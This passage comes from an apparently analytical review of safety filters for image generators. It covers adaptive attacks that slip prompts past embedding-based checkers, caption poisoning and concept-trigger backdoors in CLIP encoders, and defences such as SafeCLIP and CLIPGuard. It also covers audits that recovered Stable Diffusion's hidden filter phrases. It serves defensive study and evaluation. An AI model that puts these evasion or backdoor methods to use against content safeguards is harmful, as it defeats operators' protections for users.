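These are very good results, but the unfamiliar collections contain the same two kinds of attack as the training data. The results show that the checker can handle new examples of these attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle new methods. The comparison also favours SafeGuider, because GuardT2I was not trained on attacks.

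SafeGuider has little effect on harmless prompts. Pictures from ordinary captions matched their prompts as well as before, partly because SafeGuider shortens a wrongly flagged prompt instead of blocking it. However, most of these captions seem to describe everyday scenes. The training data included some harmless prompts with suspicious words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones, but the paper gives no separate error rate for them. An operator whose users work in medicine, art or news would want that number.

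SafeGuider's rewriting step is much less reliable than its check. On P4D, the checker missed only 0.46% of the prompts, yet the complete system removed only 82.6% of the nudity that NudeNet had found in the unprotected generator's pictures. Most of the remaining 17% must have come from prompts that SafeGuider had recognised as unsafe and then rewritten. Blocking those prompts would have been safer. Rewriting is kinder to careless users and, as with Disciplined Diffusion, reveals less to an attacker about where the boundary lies, but on these figures it lets through a good deal of nudity.

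### Attackers who know the checker

Yang et al. and Qi et al. each tested their own checkers with adaptive attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the generator and the checker. The attacker optimised prompts both to get past the checker and to produce a harmful picture.

The two goals conflict, because the checker reads the same embedding that guides the generator. When the attack on GuardT2I put more weight on evasion, the share of prompts that got past rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that produced a harmful picture fell from 36% to about 13%. The best compromise for the attacker was in between, where 62% got past and 25.8% of those worked:

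0.62 × 0.258 = 0.16

When the researchers let the attack run twice as long, its highest success rate rose from 16% to 24%, so neither figure appears to be the attack's upper limit. They used only 100 starting prompts and counted a picture as harmful if Stable Diffusion's own filter flagged it.

A similar attack on SafeGuider succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. When the attacker focused only on evasion, 7.34% of prompts got past SafeGuider, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity, for an overall success rate of 0.98%. Adding extra end markers to the prompt, a technique borrowed from attacks on language models, made no difference.

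The 1.84% calls for some caution because the adaptive tests started only from P4D, a collection on which SafeGuider already did very well. I2P, where it had missed about twelve times as many prompts, would have been a harder test. The samples also seem small. Most of the percentages for prompt checkers on P4D fit a set of 218 prompts, which would mean that SafeGuider missed one prompt before the attack (0.46%) and four under it (1.84%). The success rate also counts only prompts that get past the checker, so if SafeGuider catches and rewrites a prompt but the generator still produces nudity, the test counts that as a successful defence.

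The 1.84% for SafeGuider and the 16% for GuardT2I come from attacks that started from different prompts, and different detectors judged the pictures, so the figures don't show that SafeGuider is nine times as robust.

### Which results others have checked

No other group seems to have published a repeat of SafeGuider's tests, so its low figures, including those for adaptive attacks, come only from its own authors.

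Outside tests of the older designs gave worse results. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports high success rates against Latent Guard for every attack it compares, and mixed ones against GuardT2I. When Qi and colleagues tested GuardT2I, its miss rates were roughly those that Yang and colleagues had reported, but it blocked 48% to 73% of harmless captions instead of the intended 5%. The threshold may not suit captions unlike those used to choose it, or the two groups may have used different settings. Qi and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. Still, an operator should recalibrate the threshold on its own users' prompts before relying on GuardT2I.

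Miss rates are hard to compare unless the checkers flag harmless prompts equally often. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) handles this better by setting each detector's threshold to flag at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts before comparing detectors, including Latent Guard and GuardT2I, on five generators. With its threshold set this way, for example, a public text classifier caught between 11% and 46% of the harmful prompts, depending on the collection. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a classifier of the same name caught 62% to 98% of sexual prompts but also blocked about a third of harmless ones.

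### Reading the generator's own embedding

The adaptive tests are the best evidence for having the checker read the generator's text embedding, since attackers who evaded such a checker tended not to get the harmful picture. *InGuard* (2026) has since applied the idea to five newer open generators, using a small classifier.

A gap remains between checker and generator because SafeGuider reads only one row of a prompt's table of embeddings, while the generator uses all of them. Qi and colleagues got past the checker by replacing the end row of a harmful prompt's table with one from a harmless prompt. They dismiss this attack because no real prompt would produce the mixed table. That seems right for this table, but a real prompt could still have an end row that looks harmless and other rows that don't. They searched for such prompts with optimised attacks and found few.

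Newer generators that use more than one text encoder are harder to check. FLUX.1 uses CLIP and a larger encoder called T5, so a checker that reads embeddings from only one could miss unsafe content encoded by the other. Qi and colleagues reused their trained network for CLIP but had to train another for T5.

A text embedding also can't show what the generator will add. Many I2P prompts contain no explicit words but still lead to nudity because of what the generator learned from its training pictures. Among unfamiliar sexual prompts, SafeGuider and GuardT2I both missed those from I2P at the highest rate. An image checker is better able to catch these cases.

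A checker that shares the image generator's text encoder is also affected by that encoder's faults. The safety gate in *PromptSafe* (2025), which decides how strongly to protect an image, reads a summary of the text embedding and should score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. When the researchers altered that summary directly, the gate scored harmful prompts lower instead. A user who can only send text can't alter the summary directly, but someone who supplies a backdoored text encoder might be able to.

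Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a second checker should work differently from the first. The language model they tested read only the words of the prompt, and it was more accurate than Latent Guard on text optimised against CLIP's encoder. The attack didn't target the language model, so this doesn't show that the model is harder to fool. The language model took 0.38 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check 578 concepts, but that is still short compared with the time it takes to generate an image.

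Suppose a checker that reads the generator's embedding misses 5% of harmful prompts and a second checker misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of harmful prompts get past both. If the second checker reads the same embedding and misses everything the first one misses, 5% still get past both.

### Making the text encoder itself robust

Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider all leave the text encoder unchanged. A developer could instead try to make the encoder harder to fool by adapting the adversarial fine-tuning that worked for CLIP's image encoder, using small edits to prompts rather than small changes to pixels. Finding the most damaging edit is harder for prompts than for images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to change a whole letter or word.

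If training on small edits worked, the embedding of a misspelt harmful prompt would stay close to that of the correctly spelt one, so a checker that catches one should usually catch the other. The training would help less against nonsense strings. They look nothing like the harmful request whose embedding they share, so training on small edits wouldn't directly separate the two.

A robust encoder could also help the attacker if the generator uses the same one. Misspelling a request can currently spoil the picture as well as mislead the checker. With a robust encoder, a misspelt harmful prompt that still got past the checker would be more likely to produce the picture the attacker wanted.

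## Experiments that poison or backdoor embedding models

The laboratory tests so far used encoders that nobody had tampered with. A corrupt encoder passes its fault to every checker built on it, even if the developer trained the rest of the checker on clean pictures.

A safety checker built on an embedding model computes h(f(x)), where x is the picture, f is the encoder, and h is the small classifier or similarity rule applied to the embedding. If a hidden mark makes the encoder give a violent picture the same embedding as a picture of a picnic, h must return the same verdict for both, whatever h is.

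The toy filter from the first section blocks a picture with embedding (4, 3) because its similarity to the forbidden concept is 0.80, above the threshold of 0.605. If a planted mark moves the embedding to (0, 5), the similarity drops to 0 and the picture passes. A trained classifier that subtracts the second number from the first and blocks positive results also fails, because the mark changes its result from 1 to −5. Training it on more clean pictures wouldn't help, since none of them contains the mark.

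A weaker mark may fool only some checkers. If it moves the embedding to (3.5, 3.6), the similarity is still about 0.70, so the filter blocks the picture, but the classifier computes −0.1 and passes it.

### From road signs to captioned pictures

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. They trained a classifier of American road signs that labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a certain kind of sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so a user who tested the network on her own pictures would probably have accepted it.

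The researchers then retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network's accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. The backdoor had survived retraining, but it now caused mistakes in general rather than one wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

Gu and colleagues' attacker controls the training. An attacker targeting CLIP doesn't need that control, because CLIP learns from captioned pictures collected from the web, where anyone can publish them. Carlini and Terzis showed in 2021 that very little poisoned data is enough to attack such a model. According to *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024; not the Yang and Gao who built GuardT2I), altering 0.0001% of the training data was enough to make the model misread one chosen picture, and altering 0.01% was enough to plant a trigger. In a collection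 of 3 million pairs, those shares are 3 and 300 pairs respectively. In the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP, they would be 400 and 40,000, if the same shares were enough at that size. Poisoning a model trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures takes about ten thousand times as much poisoned data.

CLIP's training objective helps to explain this. It takes a batch of N captioned pictures and rewards the model for placing each picture closer to its own caption than to the others. If a picture has similarity s₁ to its own caption and s₂, …, s_N to the rest, its loss is

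−ln [ e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) ]

where τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. (A matching term does the same for each caption.) Take a batch of two and τ = 0.1. An honest picture with similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other has a loss of 0.31. A violent picture with a false caption about a picnic might have similarity 0.1 to that caption and 0.3 to the other, which gives a loss of 2.13. The false pair therefore gets more of the training's attention than the honest one, and nothing in the formula tests whether a caption is true.

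### Poisoning through captions alone

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can publish captioned pictures but knows nothing about the model and can't be sure that anyone will collect them. They put the false pairs into the training data themselves, so their success rates don't account for the chance that a collector misses or discards the pairs. The models they attacked were small CLIP models trained from scratch on a million pairs.

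One attack was designed to make the model misread a particular picture. The researchers paired each of 24 pictures with 35 captions describing something else. The model misread 23 of the 24, compared with 15 under an earlier method. The new attack did better because its captions included background details that suited the false subject.

The other attack put the trigger in the text. After training on 100 false pairs, the model ranked a picture of a boat first in 92.66% of searches that included a rare trigger word, whatever else the query contained, compared with 0.38% for a clean model. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate was 98.68%.

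The poisoned models kept nearly all their accuracy on clean inputs, but even the clean model's accuracy was low. It classified only 33.43% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the poisoned models classified between 32.03% and 34.67% correctly. On a second, noisier collection, the attack on single pictures lowered accuracy from the clean model's 11.01% to 9.02%, a relative drop of almost a fifth.

Screening out captions with odd language would probably remove mostly genuine captions. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and it averaged 409 for the false captions and 755 for the original web captions. An existing detector of inserted trigger text found only about 3.2% of the samples poisoned with the trigger sentence.

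The attack on single pictures could help someone get one known photograph past an upload check. It is little use against a check on a generator's output, because each output is a new picture. The text trigger works on new queries, so it might fool a prompt checker that uses CLIP's text encoder. But if the generator shares that encoder, the trigger would also make it produce a picture of a boat instead of what the attacker wanted.

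### Ordinary objects as triggers

In *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls the fine-tuning of a CLIP-based classifier, including the labels. He picks an ordinary visual concept, such as water, finds the training pictures that show it most strongly, and changes their labels to the class he wants without altering any pixels. After training, the classifier tends to assign that class to any picture in which the concept is prominent.

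| Attack | Attacker's access | Training data altered | Success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False captions for one picture | can publish captioned pictures | 0.0035% per picture | 95.83% | 32.23%, down from 33.43% |
| Trigger word in text | can publish captioned pictures | 0.01% | 92.66% | 32.03%, down from 33.43% |
| Visual concept, CIFAR-100 | controls fine-tuning and labels | 1% | 93.5% to 96.4% | 83.6% to 85.1%, down from 85.7% |
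| Visual concept, Tiny-ImageNet | controls fine-tuning and labels | 1% | 90.0% to 93.6% | 73.7% to 76.2%, down from 76.6% |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are standard sets of small images, with 100 and 200 kinds of object respectively. The 1% figure comes from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives 99%, which is surely an error, since a separate test with shares from 0.1% to 1% produces much the same results.

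The table leaves out a third dataset, CIFAR-10, where the attack reached 100% with ten different concepts. The target class was "airplane", and the main test also used "airplane" as the concept. That test is weak evidence of an attack, because a working classifier should label pictures of aeroplanes that way anyway. Unrelated concepts such as clocks and cushions also reached 100%, so the finding holds. However, the comparison of four versions of CLIP used only the "airplane" concept, and the test of defences on CIFAR-10 seems to have used it too.

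On CIFAR-100, five existing defences each cut the success rate of a visible patch from 96.1% to 3.1% or less. Against the concept trigger, the most effective defence lowered it only from 96.4% to 90.8%. Several of these defences try to disturb or remove something added to the picture, for example by shrinking it inside a border or redrawing it with another network, but a concept trigger adds nothing to the picture. Hu and colleagues also report that two detectors designed for encoders failed because they look for small patches that could act as triggers.

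Concept triggers suit image generators better than patches do, because users of a hosted service can ask for an extra object in the scene. If a checker passed everything that contained an umbrella, a user who knew this would only have to ask for one. But other people will also use such a trigger by accident, and a company that tested the checker on enough harmful pictures might notice that the ones with umbrellas always passed.

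The attacker in these experiments trained both the encoder and the classifier on top of it, so the results don't show that a new, honestly trained classifier would inherit the backdoor. The Swedish road sign experiment is better evidence that it would, although it used an older kind of network.

### Safer training

Yang and colleagues' defence, SafeCLIP, tries to keep false pairs out of the part of training that joins pictures to captions. It first trains the image encoder only on pictures and the text encoder only on captions. This groups a picture of a cat with other pictures of cats, and its false caption about a plane with other captions about planes. One very gentle round of normal training then links the two encoders loosely. Most false pairs now have low similarity and most genuine pairs have higher similarity, so the method sorts the data into a safe set and a risky set. Only the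 safe set gets the normal training, and it grows as training goes on.

Yang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single pictures from 93.75% to 0%, and that of image backdoors from as much as 100% to 0%, without making the model less accurate. Yao and colleagues got much worse results when they tested SafeCLIP and two other defences, RoCLIP and CleanCLIP, against their own attacks. RoCLIP replaces each picture's caption during training with the most similar one from a random pool, while CleanCLIP fine-tunes the finished model on clean data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Yao and colleagues' cleaner collection.

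| Defence | One picture | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | 92.66% | 98.68% |
| RoCLIP | 70.83% | 48.21% | 91.15% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.00% | 90.66% | 86.63% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.17% | 29.72% | 60.96% |

(The 64.17% can't be a share of 24 pictures, so it may be a misprint or an average.)

The new captions explain only part of the gap between the two papers, because the older attack on single pictures also worked 25% of the time under SafeCLIP in Yao and colleagues' test. Yao and colleagues may have used more poison. Their 35 captions for each of 24 pictures come to 0.084% of the data if they all went into one model, while Yang and colleagues assumed at most 0.05% for this kind of attack. SafeCLIP's designers were also thinking of marks in pictures, not triggers in text.

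The column for the trigger word makes RoCLIP look better than it is, because it counts only the first search result. A boat was still among the first five results 90.40% of the time.

Each defence has drawbacks. SafeCLIP adds several rounds of training before normal training begins, and only someone who trains the encoder from the start can use it. RoCLIP can make the model noticeably less accurate, according to Yang and colleagues. CleanCLIP needs a trustworthy set of captioned pictures, and Yao and colleagues used 100,000 pairs in their test. They don't report how accurate their defended models were on ordinary pictures, so the table doesn't show how the defences affected that accuracy.

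### Cleaning a picture without opening the encoder

A company that rents access to an encoder can't do any of this. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes CLIPGuard for users who can see only embeddings and similarity scores. It cleans each picture instead of repairing the encoder.

CLIPGuard covers one square of the picture at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. In the toy example, the marked picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1). Covering a patch of background might move it by 0.1. Covering the mark restores the true embedding, (0.8, 0.6), which is √(0.8² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.89 away. CLIPGuard then outlines the objects in the most sensitive squares and tries replacing each one with plausible background. If a replacement moves the embedding far enough and weakens the match with the captions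 that fitted best before, CLIPGuard keeps it and passes the cleaned picture to the encoder.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested their defence against seven kinds of trigger, including patches, faint overlays, printed objects and misleading words written in the picture. Each attack altered 10% of the training pictures, far more than a caption attack needs. On two datasets with ten kinds of object each, the defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 96–99% to 3–5%. The best rival defence in the main comparison left average success rates of 19% or more, even though the rivals had access to the model or its training data.

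Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. For printed objects on one collection, accuracy after cleaning is 52.37% in one table and 58.37% in another, for what looks like the same test. The method took 0.16 seconds for a small picture and 0.95 seconds for a larger one on a fast graphics card. Processing the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI claims, at 0.95 seconds each, would require about 4,700 such cards running continuously.

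CLIPGuard should work best when the trigger is confined to one part of the picture. Among the four older kinds of trigger, it did worst against the overlay, which covers the whole picture, though it still cut the attack's success rate to about 6%. The tests didn't include concept triggers or triggers designed to avoid CLIPGuard. A concept trigger such as water or a building could fill half the scene, and replacing it would change what the picture shows.

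In a safety checker, CLIPGuard's cleaning step could also remove the content that the checker is meant to detect. If a picture is harmless apart from one naked figure, that figure may well be the region that moves the embedding most, so CLIPGuard might paint over it. The checker would then pass the picture, and the user would receive the unpainted original. The operator could avoid this by also checking the original and blocking the picture if either version fails, but this would cause more false alarms.

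### From recognising objects to judging harm

All the poisoning experiments above measure object recognition or picture search. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) plants its backdoor in a generator and uses a safety checker, an intact NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, only to help decide whether the attack worked.

The closest evidence about a safety checker comes from evasion attacks. Croce and colleagues evaded LAION's detector by attacking only its encoder, so an untampered classifier fails when it receives the wrong embedding, as expected from the argument about h. But they altered each picture separately, whereas a poisoned encoder would have to produce such embeddings whenever the trigger appeared.

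A strong backdoor in a CLIP image encoder would probably carry over to safety checkers built on it, but how often it would succeed is much less certain. A trigger that makes a duck register as a boat moves the embedding between two harmless subjects, while a trigger aimed at a checker has to cancel the signs of nudity or violence, which may be stronger. But a checker usually has only two answers, so the attacker can succeed by making the picture resemble any harmless subject. A direct test would poison an encoder, train several safety checkers on it with clean data, and count how many harmful pictures each one passes with and without the trigger.

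The shares of poisoned data don't transfer easily either. Yao and colleagues' models learned from a million pairs, and 0.01% of the original CLIP's data would be 40,000 pairs, more than the 10,000 they consider a typical upper limit for an attacker. Many checkers use the original CLIP unchanged, and because its training is finished, nobody can poison it now through new captions. The risk is greater for companies that train a new encoder on web data or download a version that a stranger has fine-tuned. Comparing the file with the publisher's copy catches later tampering but not poison that was there from the start, and given the proofs about undetectable backdoors, a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor.

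### An unmodified checker with a second job

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) made a public NSFW classifier from the company Falconsai sort faces by ethnicity, age or gender, without changing the training data or the model.

The attack used a wrapper, a program that sits between the attacker and the classifier. The wrapper applies the same mask to every face, changing the colour, brightness or shape of large regions, and submits the masked face to the classifier. It treats the answer "nsfw" as one group and "normal" as the other. An automatic search tried many masks and kept those that best separated faces with known labels.

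| Task | Single masks, three runs | Three masks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Faces labelled black or white | 73%, 84% and 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25 or over 25 | 64% to 65% | 68% |
| Male or female | 64% to 66% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier did well on ethnicity and poorly on the other two tasks. The counts in the paper add up to 500 test faces per run, although the text mentions 1,000. With 500 faces, the one-point gain from combining the ethnicity masks could easily be chance.

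Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor because the attacker gets to run a secondary, parasitic task on somebody else's model, with the mask as the trigger. The model's owner pays for the computing and may get the blame. Other attackers install the extra task, while theirs "activates" one that is already there, since a model trained for one purpose often learns to recognise other things as well.

Repurposing is a better word for this method, since nobody planted anything. The method resembles an older one, adversarial reprogramming, which also makes a model do a new task by changing its inputs. Cerreta and Costa say theirs differs because it needs only the model's answers and exploits the model's biases.

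Both claims are open to question. The search concentrates on the regions that matter most to the classifier, and the method the researchers cite for finding these regions uses gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. As for bias, the same technique made a handwritten-digit classifier, which had no demographic bias to exploit, tell the letters A and B apart with 96.45% accuracy. In 12 runs on ethnicity, every mask made the classifier label white faces "nsfw", which the researchers think may point to a bias in the training data. But the formula that scores the masks rewards one fixed pairing of groups and answers. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists them, that pairing is white with "nsfw", so the search was set up to produce this result.

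The practical threat is modest for now. The search needs thousands of labelled faces, and someone who has those could train their own classifier. It also needs up to about 26 million queries, which took roughly five hours on the researchers' own computer. A hosted service could limit queries, though nobody has tested this defence against the attack. Small shifts, blurring, compression and changes in brightness hardly helped as defences, lowering accuracy by at most 2.1 points. The search also relies on the classifier's probabilities, so a service that returned only a yes or no would give the attacker less information.

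## Audits of released and deployed filters

An audit examines a filter as its developer released or deployed it, whereas most of the experiments so far tested checkers that researchers had set up, retrained or corrupted themselves. Many of the failures found in audits involve no attack, because the filter never checked for the content it let through.

### Recovering the words behind Stable Diffusion's filter

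In 2022 Rando and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion's undocumented filter, which stores its forbidden phrases only as embeddings.

Nobody can read a phrase directly from its embedding, but CLIP's text encoder always gives the same phrase the same embedding, so anyone can encode a guess and compare the embeddings. The guesses were easy to narrow down because the phrases were short and their subject was obvious. Rando and colleagues searched a list of explicit terms, with some extra heuristics, and recovered 15 of the 17 blocking phrases exactly and came very close on the other two. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly.

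After publishing, the researchers learned that the plain words were already online in a LAION repository. The filter had no documentation that could have linked to it. The repository lists five special care concepts, but the filter uses three, and nobody has explained the difference.

The recovered list explained the test results. The filter allowed images of violence and gore, even when the victims were children, because the special care concepts only make it stricter about sexual content.

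### Whether to document a filter

Rando and colleagues argue that the missing documentation did harm, because a company building a product on Stable Diffusion could see that the model had a safety filter but not that the product needed another one for violence. The controlled release to researchers did little to expose the gap. Stability AI announced it 12 days before opening the model to the public, and the filter was available for only the last three of those days.

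They want developers to publish how their filters work, including known weaknesses, and to name a contact for people who find new ones. They also suggest a public register of filter failures, like those for software vulnerabilities. They make the same criticism of closed services. OpenAI had described its DALL·E filter in a blog post without listing the concepts it blocked, so outsiders cannot tell safety rules from censorship.

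The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit language. The researchers consider this a valid reason but think the disadvantages of hiding them outweigh it. Putting the phrases on a separate page with a content warning would probably have addressed the developers' concern.

A better argument for secrecy is that details help attackers. Rando and colleagues answer with an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Cryptography can achieve this because the secret is a key, which the owner can quickly replace. A learned checker has no such key, since its weights are both the design and the secret, and replacing them means retraining it. In Croce and colleagues' tests, keeping the final network of LAION's detector secret preserved a little protection against altered pictures.

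Keeping a filter secret also protects a hosted service less than a company might hope. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports successful attacks on image checkers by an attacker who sees only whether each picture is accepted or rejected.

The two sides are partly arguing about different information. A developer can publish a filter's categories, error rates and known failures while keeping its weights and thresholds private. Someone looking for gaps would learn a little from the list of categories, but could learn the same from a few test prompts, which an honest customer is less likely to run. For Stable Diffusion, even this compromise was unnecessary, because the filter's weights and thresholds were already public and the developers had hidden only the information customers needed.

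### Unsafe subjects in busy pictures

Rando and colleagues also found that the filter was worse at recognising nudity when it took up only a small part of a detailed scene. CLIP's embedding represents the whole picture, so the rest of the scene moves the embedding further from that of the forbidden phrase.

In a toy version where each embedding has two numbers, the forbidden concept, nudity, has the embedding (1, 0), and an ordinary street has (0, 1). If half of a picture's content is nudity, its embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to the forbidden concept is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. If only a fifth of the content is nudity, the embedding is (0.2, 0.8) and the similarity falls to about 0.24. With the threshold of 0.605 from the first section, the filter blocks only the first picture, although a person would call both explicit.

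Larger and newer classifiers have a similar problem. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 unsafe pictures and varied the harmless elements around the unsafe subject. They call these variations context shifts. The classifiers they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini, each missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. They then trained a language model to rewrite requests so that the resulting pictures were harder to detect, and found the same kind of failure in commercial image and video services.

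The range between classifiers matters more than the highest or lowest figure, because the percentages depend on the mix of pictures. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of plain pictures and 40% of busy ones. It misses 21% of a set that is half plain and half busy, but 5.8% of a set that is nine tenths plain. A set built to explore difficult contexts should produce higher miss rates than ordinary use. It also contains only unsafe pictures, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

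Rando and colleagues suggested cutting each picture into its components and checking them one at a time. This should help with a small explicit figure in a large scene, but each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless components and its errors are independent, it blocks nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of harmless pictures with ten components. Checking components separately also misses harm that comes from their combination, such as a cheerful group posing in front of a disaster.

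### Harm that depends on where the viewer lives

Some pictures are harmful only to people who know what a detail means. For example, a number on a shirt may be a neo-Nazi code in one country and meaningless in another. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) includes 10,709 prompts for such pictures, written for six world regions. Each describes an ordinary-looking scene with a detail whose harmful meaning appears in at least two independent sources. The benchmark also includes 2,648 control prompts, such as depictions of violence or fraud, that anyone would recognise as harmful.

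They ran samples of both through the prompt and image checkers used with five open generators (four versions of Stable Diffusion, and FLUX.1). They also ran Stable Diffusion's own filter on one image for every prompt, and Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, on the prompts.

| Checker | Culture-specific prompts passed | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt checker, shared by five generators | 98.9% | 92.1% |
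| Image checkers, by generator | 95.0% to 98.9% | 91.4% to 97.1% |
| Prompt and image checkers together, by generator | 94.4% to 97.8% | 83.6% to 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter, all prompts | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompts only | 45.6% | 49.5% |

On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts in Jang and colleagues' sample got past both checkers, but so did about 88% of the controls, which depict subjects such as violence or fraud openly. The paper presents the culture-specific results as a cultural blind spot in deployed moderation, but the controls suggest that most of these failures occurred because developers didn't build the filters to block those subjects, or built them badly. The hidden meanings could account for at most the remaining 8 percentage points or so, and even that comparison is rough, because the controls include no political or religious prompts.

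The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with the prompt checker having blocked 2 of 180 culture-specific prompts and 11 of 140 controls.

Stable Diffusion's filter shows the coverage problem most clearly. Jang and colleagues ran it on pictures from 1,680 prompts in MM-SafetyBench, an older collection, and it passed 93.3% of the pictures overall but only 35.8% in the sexual category. One would expect this from Rando and colleagues' list of phrases, so the result is a useful confirmation by another group with different prompts.

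The paper also compares its 96.3% with 0.6% to 55.2% for earlier attacks, and notes that its prompts needed no optimisation. But it is easier to get past a filter with a subject the filter doesn't cover. A picture can also pass without showing the harmful detail. In a side test on South Asian examples, language-model judges rated how well the pictures matched their descriptions at only 4.3 to 5.0 out of 10, so some pictures that passed may have been harmless.

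Llama Guard blocked the culture-specific prompts slightly more often than the controls, whereas a blind spot would make it block them less often. Jang and colleagues say the argument shouldn't rest on this total, partly because Meta designed the model for conversations, and point instead to the religious prompts, of which it blocked only 37.1%. That result has no control figure for comparison. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so nobody can tell how many of Llama Guard's blocks reflect an understanding of the hidden meaning and how many are false alarms on everyday scenes.

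Better evidence for a cultural gap comes from another part of the paper, where language models scored each prompt's harm from 0 to 10. The culture-specific prompts averaged 7.74 when the model was given background knowledge of the relevant region and 6.92 when it wasn't. The background made no difference to the scores for the controls. To check that the scores weren't higher just because the model had been told to act as an expert, Jang and colleagues gave the East Asian judge the European background instead. Its average fell from 7.67 to 7.16, which was lower than the 7.45 it gave with no background.

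The effect was usually smaller with other models as judges, and some of it also appeared on the controls. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, background knowledge raised scores by 0.40 points on the culture-specific prompts and 0.20 on the controls. Cultural knowledge therefore seems to change a judge's verdict, but how much depends heavily on the judge.

To close this gap, a developer would first have to decide whose judgment of harm to follow. At least one native speaker confirmed that each culture-specific prompt was harmful, but only 26 volunteers covered all six regions, two of them for South America. Jang and colleagues removed disputed symbols and political dissent. They also admit that their treatment of South American folk saints is provisional, because some criminals have adopted saints whom many law-abiding people venerate. An image checker that learned to block those saints would also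 block devotional pictures.

### Components that understand a request differently

Filters can also fail when two components each work but interpret a request differently. DALL·E 3 has a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, found that the language model's interpretation of a request can differ from the CLIP embedding that guides the image. The language model may then approve or soften a request correctly under its own interpretation, while the generator produces a different image.

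Retraining either part alone might not remove the difference. A prompt checker that uses the generator's embedding, like those in the section on prompt checkers, avoids much of it. Checking the finished picture also does, because the picture reflects how the generator processed the prompt.

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures, half of which limit what a user can learn from the service. When a refusal comes back faster than an image would, the user can learn something about which check stopped the request. To prevent this, they suggest delaying refusals by random amounts that follow the same distribution as the times for successful requests, so that the two have similar timing. People whose prompts are wrongly refused would then wait longer to find out.

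They would also stop showing users the rewritten prompt. In a chat service, instructing the language model to keep it secret isn't enough, because a clever user may get the model to reveal it anyway. The service would instead delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation as soon as the image model has used it, and might restore it when the user asks for a variation. The third measure of this kind is to send the user's browser only the technical detail it needs.

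Another proposal is to store refused prompts for a limited time and immediately refuse them if they are sent again. This saves computing and makes it harder to study the filters by sending the same prompt repeatedly, and the time limit clears out wrong refusals. The method only works on exact repeats. An instant refusal would also reveal that the prompt was stored, unless the service added the random delay to these refusals too.

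Villa and colleagues suggest translating prompts from languages with little safety training into a well-covered language before checking them. The generator should presumably receive the translation too, since otherwise the service would create a new mismatch between the text it checks and the text it uses to generate the image. Finally, they propose building filters as modules and running the same ones on old and new generators, so that older models don't keep weaknesses the company has already fixed elsewhere. A flaw in a shared module would affect every generator that uses it, but the company would only have to fix it once.

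Three of these measures make a service more opaque, yet the same paper criticises OpenAI for relying on internal filters that lack transparency and asks companies to adopt filters that the wider community can test. A company could satisfy both positions by publishing its filters' design while hiding the traces of individual requests. But outside auditors also use those traces. For example, hiding the rewritten prompt would make it harder for other researchers to find the mismatch that Villa and colleagues found.

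### Developers' own figures

A developer can inspect its own system, so it could in principle publish answers to questions that outsiders can't resolve. But OpenAI's published results mostly describe the chain of safeguards as a whole.

OpenAI hired outside testers, through its own network and Scale AI, to try to get forbidden pictures from GPT-4o's 2025 image generator using any tactics they chose. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, on which the system scored 0.971 for avoiding unsafe output with all safety layers active.

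In the 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI used its own prompts, and 1.09% of them led to a harmful picture reaching the user. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because the prompts were different and the criteria had changed. OpenAI says that it has moved from matching pictures against a list of categories to judging how much real harm an output could do, so a picture that counted as a failure in 2025 might not count in 2026.

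The 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of how well the blocking layers work. If every blocked attempt (21.9% of the total) would otherwise have produced a harmful picture, the blocks stopped 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%, of the harmful pictures. The same calculation gives about 99% for sexual content and 97% for hate, so at least one other category must be below 95%. The real rates could be lower, because some blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures.

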